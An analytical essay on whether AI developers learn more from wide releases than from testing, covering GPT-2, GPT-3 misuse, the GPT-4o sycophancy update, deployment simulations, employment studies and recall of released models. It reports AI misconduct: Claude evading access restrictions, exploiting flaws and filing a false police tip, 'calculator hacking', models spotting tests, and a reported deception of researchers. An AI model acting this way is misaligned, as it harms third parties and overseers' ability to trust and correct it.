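To show that OpenAI made a mistake, a critic would need evidence that people in 2019 had good reason to think the danger was small, or that the delay did harm. Opinion at the time was divided. Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that the reaction from academic researchers in the field was largely negative, and that some called the model nothing special and the secrecy a bid for publicity. Howard feared that such technology could fill the web with plausible text that nobody could filter out. The online magazine The Gradient published both an open letter asking OpenAI to release the model and an essay titled *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full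 Language Model*.

The evidence that GPT-2 did no harm has gaps. OpenAI looked for misuse mainly by watching public websites and forums, and it acknowledged that this would not reveal what skilled criminals or governments were doing.

Brundage's larger worry was about the burden of proof. He argued that if OpenAI remembers GPT-2 as a false alarm, its staff may come to need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they delay anything. In *Our principles*, Altman comes somewhat closer to Brundage's account. He still calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but says it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

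### The commercial interest in releasing

A company that says the public should use its products for safety reasons also earns money from that use. The psychologist Gary Marcus told Nolan that OpenAI's 2025 document felt like marketing and an excuse for releasing systems without proper testing. Competition also affects when OpenAI releases its products. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model, Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward, TechCrunch reported. By then OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year.

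OpenAI's financial interest in releasing its models does not refute the argument, because whether testing misses important harms does not depend on who profits from saying so. But it is a reason to give less weight to OpenAI's judgement that a release is worth the risk. Even if the argument is sound, the company could release too fast, because the pace that earns the most revenue may not be the best one for learning.

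Developers sometimes act against this interest, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and Anthropic did with the first Claude. Such decisions are better evidence of their motives than statements of principle. Outsiders could also make some release decisions. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access during a staged release, so that auditors can publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

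Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop. OpenAI sets its conditions for release in its Preparedness Framework, a policy on potentially catastrophic risks. Fortune (2025) reported that the framework's April 2025 update left open the possibility of releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. A second such model might add little danger, but the case for learning by release gives OpenAI hardly any reason to release it, because the public would already be learning from the rival's model.

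## What real use has revealed that testing missed

After GPT-2, OpenAI stopped publishing the weights of its strongest language models. In June 2020 it began giving developers and researchers access to GPT-3, a much more capable model, through an API. OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency, in a comment on open-weight models, that it is hard to predict how people will use a model. The company therefore felt safer widening access over time than publishing a model it could no longer control.

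### Misuse that OpenAI had not planned for

OpenAI reviewed the first two years of this arrangement in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). Before the release, it had worried most about influence operations, in which governments or political groups spread misleading content, and it designed its first rules and detection systems with such risks in mind. It then caught hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including writing spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

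OpenAI had not foreseen some of this misuse and had expected some of it to be rarer. It does not say which was which. The difference matters because, where the company already knew about the danger, real use only corrected its estimate of how common the misuse would be.

The standard tests of the time would have been little help. Some measured one narrow thing, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped every kind of offence under "toxicity". Many used multiple-choice questions, although customers mostly wanted the model to write. OpenAI responded by developing its own measures, as well as software to detect content such as hate speech. It used that software to filter the training data of later models.

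OpenAI corrected one of its assumptions through a very small release. The company had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. It then let a few customers generate longer texts and found that the limit had little effect on how often people broke its rules. OpenAI began to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the greater risk.

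A pilot with a few chosen customers would probably have missed the medical spam, since spammers rarely pass vetting. But finding it didn't require a release to everyone. For most of those two years, new customers had to join a waiting list, which OpenAI ended only once it was more confident that it could catch misuse.

OpenAI gives no dates that would show how long detection took. It admits that it was slower to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. Detection also depended on OpenAI running the model itself. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI describes working with Microsoft to find and stop state-backed hackers who were using two later models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the hackers had run those models on their own computers, OpenAI would have had no records to search.

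### The trial users who liked being flattered

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version turned out to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse, behaviour that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what the company knew before the release.

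The new version had done well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it while others kept the old one. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI released it despite their concerns because the test results were good. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

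The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and other signals had made it clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI recognised the problem about three days after the rollout began and had removed the update after about five.

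More trial users would probably not have helped, because the A/B test relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, which the update had also added as a training signal. OpenAI believes this new signal helped to weaken another that had been holding sycophancy in check. The model had learned to please people, and the test partly measured how much it pleased them, so a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

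A trial of the same size with different questions might well have caught the problem. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. People often enjoy a compliment at first but tire of hearing it repeatedly. If a few hundred people had used the model for a week and then described it in their own words, some of them would probably have mentioned the flattery.

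Researchers can also study the problem in the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before the April update, but it added those tests to its pre-release checks only after the release gave it a reason to do so.

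OpenAI also decided that problems of this kind could block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and it planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. It learned how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. No test of a model could have shown this, because it is about the users. But ChatGPT was already in wide use, so the company could have learned it without releasing a faulty update.

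### Claude on real websites

A system can also cause trouble in the outside world before its developer releases it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had acted on real websites and servers in ways nobody intended. In some cases Claude got around restrictions on data access, and in others it exploited a basic software flaw or submitted a sensitive form. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the impact was minimal. It attributes most cases to persistence, meaning Claude found a way around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

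In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and it filled in the form as though it might have information, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The tip was still in the site's records, labelled as spam, and had never reached investigators. The label prevented any harm, but it also made the incident very hard to notice from outside.

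A transcript review that Anthropic began in July uncovered most of the cases. Such a review can miss a lot, as a related investigation shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious incidents, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security tests that were supposed to have no internet connection but had one because of a configuration error.

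Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth dated from January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, after staff preparing transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, noticed a batch the search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incident as severe.

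In response to the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains Claude. In *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Rijo (2026) points out that the report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs that went wrong. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can estimate how often Claude behaves this way.

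Anthropic learned from these cases through Claude's contact with real websites, without needing to release the model. This supports the argument that developers should learn more before release. It also complicates the idea that testing is the harmless alternative, because a test on the live web puts people at risk who never agreed to take part, such as the Philadelphia police.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

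The *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers to an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the world. It adds that no set of tests can anticipate every way a model might fail. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models and tried to narrow it.

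The OpenAI researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and other AI models count the known kinds. After the release, they repeat the counts on real conversations and compare the results. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

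One of OpenAI's existing tests uses prompts that have caused trouble in the past. The researchers looked at kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The test correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, hardly better than chance, while the simulation was right 92% of the time.

The simulation was worse at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, which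 better engineering might remove.

Calculator hacking is also the study's best evidence that some surprises are avoidable. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their audit would have exposed it before release. They acknowledge that this is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

Another weakness of ordinary tests is that a model may recognise them and behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of ordinary tests as tests. It gave the same label to only 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

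The simulation partly supports the case for iterative deployment, because it uses conversations from one release to test the next model. But a developer can still learn much from conversations that are several model generations old. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data.

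A simulation might also prevent incidents like the one in Philadelphia. If an unreleased model can act on live systems during a test, the test can cause the harm it is meant to predict. For coding tasks, the researchers therefore had another AI model imitate the responses of the outside systems. When the imitating model could consult the original records and a copy of the code, a third model did no better than chance at telling the real transcript from the simulated one in each pair. These tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, and the open web would be harder to imitate.

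### How much use it takes to see a rare harm

As with the pilots described earlier, if a system fails independently in a proportion *p* of uses, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* uses without a failure is about 3/*n*. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, a developer therefore needs about three million uses without a failure. The table compares a pilot in which 1,000 people each use a system ten times a day with a wide release that gets 100 million uses a day.

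| Failure rate to rule out | Uses needed without a failure | Time in the pilot | Time in the wide release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 hours | 3 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 days | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 300 days | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 8 years | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 820 years | 30 days |

This is the strongest statistical argument for wide release, since no pilot can run for 820 years. But many failures can still follow a clean record. At a rate of one in a million, the wide release would produce 100 a day.

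The same limit applies to simulations. Williams and colleagues set out to detect new misbehaviour that occurs in at least about 0.003% of conversations, the bound the rule gives for 100,000 clean conversations. They warn that a one-in-ten-million catastrophic failure would probably not appear in a simulation of one million conversations. The chance of seeing it would be about 10%.

The rule also assumes that the failure could occur in any use and that somebody would notice it. If only one conversation in a thousand is about medicine doses, three million conversations include 3,000 that could reveal a dosing error. If observers notice one failure in ten, they need 30 million uses instead of three million. And if a failure depends on the person, repeated use by the same people adds little information. Three million conversations with 30,000 people may rule out a harm that affects more than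 one person in 10,000, but not one that affects one in a million.

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, but that number is misleadingly large. Most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so Claude had no opportunity to reach anyone else's system. The 9.2 million that Anthropic selected for review are a better starting point, though Claude had no such opportunity in many of those either.

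### Which harms a wide release can reveal

Wide release works best for finding harms that are rare, visible and independent of each other. Suppose a translation app drops the word "not" from one medicine leaflet in a million. A pharmacist will probably notice, the developer can fix the fault, and one mistake does not make the next more likely.

The published cases mostly concern more common problems. The flattery in GPT-4o was obvious within three days. At the rate measured in GPT-5.4, reading about 8,500 conversations would give a 95% chance of finding a case of calculator hacking. OpenAI discovered the medical spam while it was still restricting access to GPT-3. These cases support trying systems in realistic conditions, but they are weak evidence that a developer has to release a system to millions of people at once.

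A wide release doesn't reveal slow harms any sooner than a small one. The 43 minutes in the table are long enough to find a failure that happens in a single conversation, but not to find out whether people lose a skill after two years of relying on a chatbot. By the time such an effect appears, a wide release has exposed millions of people to it. A long pilot is better, provided the effect does not depend on everyone using the system. The simulation by Williams and colleagues can't replace either one here, because it covers only the model's next reply.

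Hidden harms can escape notice however many people use a system. If a model writes code with a subtle security flaw, the program may run for years and its users may be satisfied with it. Wider use produces more flawed programs, but nobody learns of the flaws unless someone inspects the code. The January incident at Anthropic went unnoticed only because nobody had looked in the right files, and it still took months to fix. A model that deliberately concealed its actions would be harder to catch.

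A record without failures is weak evidence of safety when a single failure would be catastrophic. Suppose a failure would do $10 billion of damage. After three million uses without one, the failure rate could still be as high as one in a million, which is an expected loss of $10,000 per use. To lower that upper limit to one cent per use, the developer would need three trillion uses without a failure, or about 82 years of the wide release in the table. Long before then, the developer would need other evidence that the system was safe, such as an understanding of how it works or a safeguard that limits the damage.

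### What developers choose to publish

Nearly everything known about these cases comes from the companies involved. OpenAI said in 2022 that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents, but the most precise figure in its account of GPT-3 is "hundreds". OpenAI's report on flattery and Anthropic's report on Claude don't make the companies look good, so the failures they describe are easier to believe than the absence of other failures.

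When testing catches a fault before release, the developer usually repairs it and the public never hears about it, so testing looks less effective than it is. (The reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers are an exception.) If a fault goes unnoticed even after release, nobody can write about it, so release looks better at finding faults than it is.

Researchers also cannot observe what longer testing would have found. OpenAI says it could not have gained its insights into GPT-3 without real-world deployment, but it did not keep a second team testing the model in private for those two years. A developer could make this comparison with a new model by having one team continue testing after the release without seeing user reports. The company would then check which problems that team found, which ones only users found, and how long each took. The retrospective audit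 by Williams and colleagues comes closest to this, and testing could have found the one new kind of misbehaviour it examined.

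## How well society learns from wide use

People can recognize a chatbot's flattery by reading its conversations. Finding out whether AI is costing young people jobs is harder, because it requires estimating how many jobs they would have had without it. Sam Altman says that society has to use each new level of AI before deciding how to proceed. For questions like the one about jobs, that approach works only if there are still non-users to compare with users.

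### What a trial can establish

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the strongest evidence that AI helps with reading medical images comes from breast screening and colonoscopy. Researchers have tested AI in both through randomised trials. The largest breast-screening results come from a Swedish trial, reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI sorted the mammograms into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and helped the readers spot signs of cancer.

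| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Chance decided who got AI, so the two groups should have been alike in everything else. The researchers had chosen their main outcome, the last row of the table, in advance. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates amount to roughly 82 cancers with AI and 93 without. This difference of 11 cancers is a 12% fall, but chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 (√(82 + 93)). The fall is therefore not statistically significant, although ecancer, a cancer news site, reported it as a reduction without qualification. The trial did establish that AI was not worse by more than 20%, the margin in its protocol. It would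 have needed about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true fall of 12%.

The published rates also imply that radiologists caught nearly 80 more cancers at screening with AI than without it, while only 11 fewer surfaced later. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced after the study ended, or never have caused trouble. A health service that switched every clinic to AI and counted the cancers it caught would have seen the first number and missed the second. (The improvement was in invasive cancers and not in the earliest kind, which makes harmless finds a less likely explanation.)

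The trial's limited scale also limited the possible harm. If the AI had missed cancers, it would have done so only for the half of the women in the trial who were screened with it. An interim safety analysis checked for this and found that, among the first 80,033 women, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without.

A comparison group can also correct what users believe. In early 2025 the evaluator METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software they knew well and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports that the programmers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards estimated that it had made them 20% faster. Coding tools have since improved so much that the 19% is out of date, but the programmers' mistake is still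 a reason to be wary of learning about AI's effects by asking its users.

### Whether AI is costing young people jobs

Nobody ran a trial before releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists have had to infer its effects on employment from what happened afterward. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) explains that, in theory, AI could reduce employment by replacing workers or increase it by making companies productive enough to want more of them.

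*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence, based on payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower in June 2026 than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed ones. This gap arose mainly because companies hired fewer young people, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

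*Generative AI* (2026), a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for France's central bank, also found a change in hiring, with permanent hires of young people falling more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at companies that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

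Statistics Canada reached a more sceptical conclusion in November 2026, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

| Country | What fell | Where there was no comparable fall | Conclusion about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations | Employment of experienced workers | A possible cause, not an established one |
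| France | Permanent hires of young people, more so in exposed occupations | Total employment at companies that use AI intensively | The first changes are in hiring and departures, not in total jobs |
| Canada | Youth hiring, including in jobs with little exposure | | Little evidence that AI is to blame |

These studies conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in Canada in occupations highly exposed to AI had more trouble finding work than those in less exposed ones, but it traced this difference back to 2019, before ChatGPT.

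### Why four years of use have not settled it

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers in the United States fell by 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by 10% in the others, which gives the American figure, a relative shortfall of 19% (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Attributing that whole shortfall to AI assumes that the exposed occupations would also have grown by 10% without it. If they would have shrunk by 5% anyway, because employers had hired too many people during the pandemic, AI would account for a shortfall of only about 6% (0.89/0.95 = 0.94).

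Many other shocks occurred in those years. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates when the Stanford findings first appeared in August 2025. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper by Tucker (2026), estimates that interest-rate shocks could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment, but finds no evidence that they explain the rapid fall in hiring at the most exposed companies. For Canada, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) lists the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States as possible causes besides AI.

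Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't is an unreliable way to measure AI's effect on hiring. By early 2026, two-thirds of French companies with 20 or more employees used generative AI, according to a survey of about 7,000 firms by Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France. The remaining third are not a fair comparison group, since a growing company may be more likely both to buy AI and to hire. Companies that don't use AI also compete with those that do, so AI may affect their hiring too.

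Comparing occupations has a similar problem. Suppose 100 young people work in jobs exposed to AI and 100 work in other jobs. If AI leads five of the first group to move to the other jobs, the totals become 95 and 105. Employment in the exposed jobs is then 9.5% lower than in the others, although only 5% of the first group moved and nobody is out of work.

Some effects have also not appeared yet. The French companies expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. In the American data, the gap grew from 15% to 19% in eleven months. If companies train fewer beginners now, they will run short of experienced staff only when those beginners would have become experienced.

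Economists have still learned something from wide use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of the economy-wide job losses that some people had predicted. The case that AI contributed to the employment gap among young Americans has also become stronger, because the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. But the gap shrinks when the economists account for education, some of it appeared before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller one. AI is probably hurting the job prospects of some young Americans, but nobody knows how many. On whether AI is the cause of the gap, the economists write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that they "cannot yet answer that question definitively".

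In August 2025 Brynjolfsson told Fast Company (2025) that the team was "just observing what happened" and had not chosen which companies got AI.

### Giving it to some people first

Suppose a government wants to know whether an AI tutor helps pupils. It gives the tutor to every school in September, and by June average test scores have fallen by 5 points. The exam was also harder that year, so nobody can say how much of the fall is due to the tutor.

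Now suppose that a lottery picks half the schools to start this year and the rest start next year. Scores fall by 5 points in the first half and 3 in the second. If *τ* is the effect of the tutor and *s* the effect of everything else that happened to all schools that year, then

change in first half − change in second half = (*τ* + *s*) − *s* = *τ*

so the tutor lowered scores by 2 points. The government needs enough schools for local accidents to average out, but it does not need to know that the exam was harder.

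This changes how much a wide release can teach. In Gans's model, full adoption teaches the most. For a harm that people can detect only by comparison, it teaches nothing. If a share *x* of *N* people use a system, and their outcomes vary independently with variance *σ*², the variance of the estimated effect is

*σ*²/[*Nx*(1 − *x*)]

The estimate is most precise when half the people use the system, and no estimate is possible when everybody does. It is equally precise at 5% and at 95%, so a developer could learn as much about such a harm by releasing the system to 5% of people as to 95%, while exposing a nineteenth as many. A developer determined to release widely can still keep much of the information by making a small, randomly chosen group wait.

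Facebook's early rollout is a real example, although its founders didn't intend it as an experiment. Between 2004 and 2006 the site opened to American colleges a few at a time. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges that were still waiting, and found that Facebook's arrival made students' mental health worse. They couldn't have made this comparison if Facebook had opened everywhere on the same day.

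AI companies often stagger their releases too, but they usually start with paying customers or vetted partners, who already differ from everyone else. A lottery among similar customers would solve that problem, though people in the waiting group could still use a product that a rival has released to everyone. If 40% of the pupils in the waiting schools use another company's chatbot at home, and it affects them in the same way, the measured effect shrinks from 2 points to 1.2. The government would then need almost three times as many schools to detect it.

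When METR began a larger trial with programmers in August 2025, many did not want to work without AI, so some refused to take part and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for. In February 2026, METR judged that the results were not a reliable measure of how much AI was speeding people up.

Slow effects are even harder to measure, because once the second group of schools has started, no group is without the tutor. Researchers can still compare two years of use with one, then three with two, and add up the differences, but only if both groups use the same tutor. With AI, the second group would probably start with a newer model. Making the second group wait longer avoids this problem, but half the pupils then go longer without a tutor that might help them.

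### How medicine divides up the learning

Drug regulators learn different things from small trials and from wide use. Researchers usually test a new drug first on 20 to 100 people, to find out what dose they can tolerate. A second phase tests it on up to several hundred patients, and a third compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. If the regulator approves the drug, monitoring continues among everyone who takes it, mainly to catch harms too rare for the trials to detect.

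RotaShield was a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In trials, 5 of 10,054 infants who received the vaccine and 1 of 4,633 infants who did not receive it developed a dangerous bowel blockage. The difference could easily have been due to chance, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved the vaccine in August 1998. By July 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of blockages in vaccinated infants, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending the vaccine's use. The manufacturer withdrew it that October.

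The reports could not prove that the vaccine caused the condition, because some infants develop it without being vaccinated. Investigators established the link by comparing the vaccination dates of affected infants with those of healthy infants of the same age. Later estimates put the risk at about one in 10,000. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines tested each on more than 60,000 infants before approval, specifically to look for this harm.

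Wide use revealed a rare harm here because earlier trials had answered the common questions, someone was collecting reports, and doctors had recorded who got the vaccine and when. General-purpose AI mostly reaches the public without the third phase, and no outsider has a record of who has used it for what.

Regulators could not copy the vaccine system exactly for AI, though. A vaccine stays the same for years, but AI products change faster. The Swedish screening trial began before ChatGPT existed, and its main result came out in January 2026. A trial that long may describe an AI product that nobody sells any more. A vaccine also has one purpose, so researchers know which outcome to measure, while people use the same chatbot to write code, revise for exams and ask about a rash. Researchers cannot run a trial for every use, but they can run trials for the few with the most at stake, as they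 did in Sweden.

Trials of individuals also work badly when one person's use affects other people. Suppose AI helps 100 job applicants write better letters, and ten of them get jobs that would otherwise have gone to applicants without it. The trial would show a large benefit even though no more people had jobs. To measure the effect on employment, researchers would have to give AI to some towns and not others, which is much harder, and nearly impossible when anyone with a phone can already use it.

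### Who has to act on the answer

The CDC recommended suspending RotaShield less than a year after its approval. The study of Facebook appeared 18 years after the site opened, when social media had billions of users. Gans cites social media's possible harm to children as an unintended effect with no simple regulatory solution, because the platforms are everywhere. Governments eventually banned leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon, but only after the lead had poisoned people and Freon had damaged the ozone layer. Besides small experiments, Gans therefore calls for continuous research to catch effects as soon as they appear.

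Governments have begun to require reports of some AI incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

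The definition is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably not have counted. Neither would a fall in the hiring of young people, which is not an incident and which no single developer could observe.

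There is little public evidence yet of whether the reports lead to action. The act exempts them from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027. Confidentiality may encourage developers to be frank, but it also prevents outside researchers from taking a handful of worrying reports and looking for a comparison group, as the investigators did with RotaShield.

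For slow harms, the closest equivalent is a set of economic indicators that Brynjolfsson and colleagues maintain at Stanford, with monthly updates on the employment of young workers. The indicators are a good warning system, but nobody is obliged to respond to them. A government could decide in advance how large the gap must become before it subsidises first jobs in exposed occupations, much as the Swedish researchers fixed their 20% margin before they saw the results. It could also test the subsidy by introducing it first in randomly chosen regions.

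## Whether a release can be undone

In Gans's models, a planner can withdraw AI either completely or not at all, but most real releases fall somewhere in between. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, argues that how reversible an action is depends on how much of its effect would fade once people stopped sustaining it and how much they could actively reverse. If OpenAI switched off ChatGPT, some pupils would go back to writing their own essays and others would use a different chatbot. The companies that built chatbots to compete with ChatGPT would carry on.

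### Copies on other people's computers

In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models. About a week later, someone posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked GitHub to remove a tool for downloading them, but by then people all over the world had copies. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Other users soon uploaded copies there again.

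A developer has no technical way to reach a file on a stranger's computer, so there is little reason to expect the next attempt at a recall to go better. A partial recall may still be possible, because the largest models need expensive hardware and most people who use them rely on a hosting company. If hosting companies dropped a dangerous model, casual users would lose access to it, but a well-funded criminal could still run it.

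A release that can't be undone can also make only a temporary difference. OpenAI argued in its 2024 comment on open-weight models that today's most advanced capabilities will eventually spread widely in any case. If a rival would have published an equally capable model six months later, the first developer has only brought the danger forward by six months. This is a good argument when applied to a single release, but it is a poor argument about releases as a whole because every developer can use it to defend the next one.

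Developers control the models on their own servers, including versions that customers have fine-tuned. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same day as the model they are based on. Governments can use this control too. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately. It restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check.

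Some of a model's abilities can survive even this kind of shutdown. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 training Alpaca, a small imitation of one of OpenAI's models, on 52,000 of that model's answers. Alpaca was much weaker than the best models, but OpenAI could not switch it off.

### Users who want a model back

OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. The dates below come from Willison (2025), *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*; OpenAI (2026); and Wu (2026), *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*.

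| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Launched GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | Made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice |
| 8 August 2025 | Promised to bring it back for subscribers |
| 12 August 2025 | Had restored it for all paying users |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced its retirement |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired it from ChatGPT |

The protest changed OpenAI's mind within a day. Altman later admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch of GPT-5 (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*). Some users needed GPT-4o for their work, but more seem to have missed it as a companion. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the campaign and found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% and of dependence for work in about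 13%. The posts came from only 381 accounts, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users.

The second removal came 190 days after the first. By then, OpenAI had made its newer models warmer and let users adjust their tone, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Users' attachment delayed the retirement by about six months but did not prevent it. OpenAI removed the model in August to simplify its product, and it might have resisted the protest if it had thought the model was seriously harmful.

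A release may be easier to undo early on. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update of April 2025 within days and met no campaign like the one over its removal of GPT-4o in August, when that model had been the default for 451 days. But the cases also differ because the April withdrawal returned users to a model they knew instead of taking one away.

Some people see the campaign as a warning. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* relays a researcher's argument that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, and VentureBeat reports a similar argument. The protest alone can't show that this happened, since people also complained when Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, and the company brought the old one back after 79 days. Whatever the cause, a developer that discovers such a harm late will meet resistance from the people most exposed to it.

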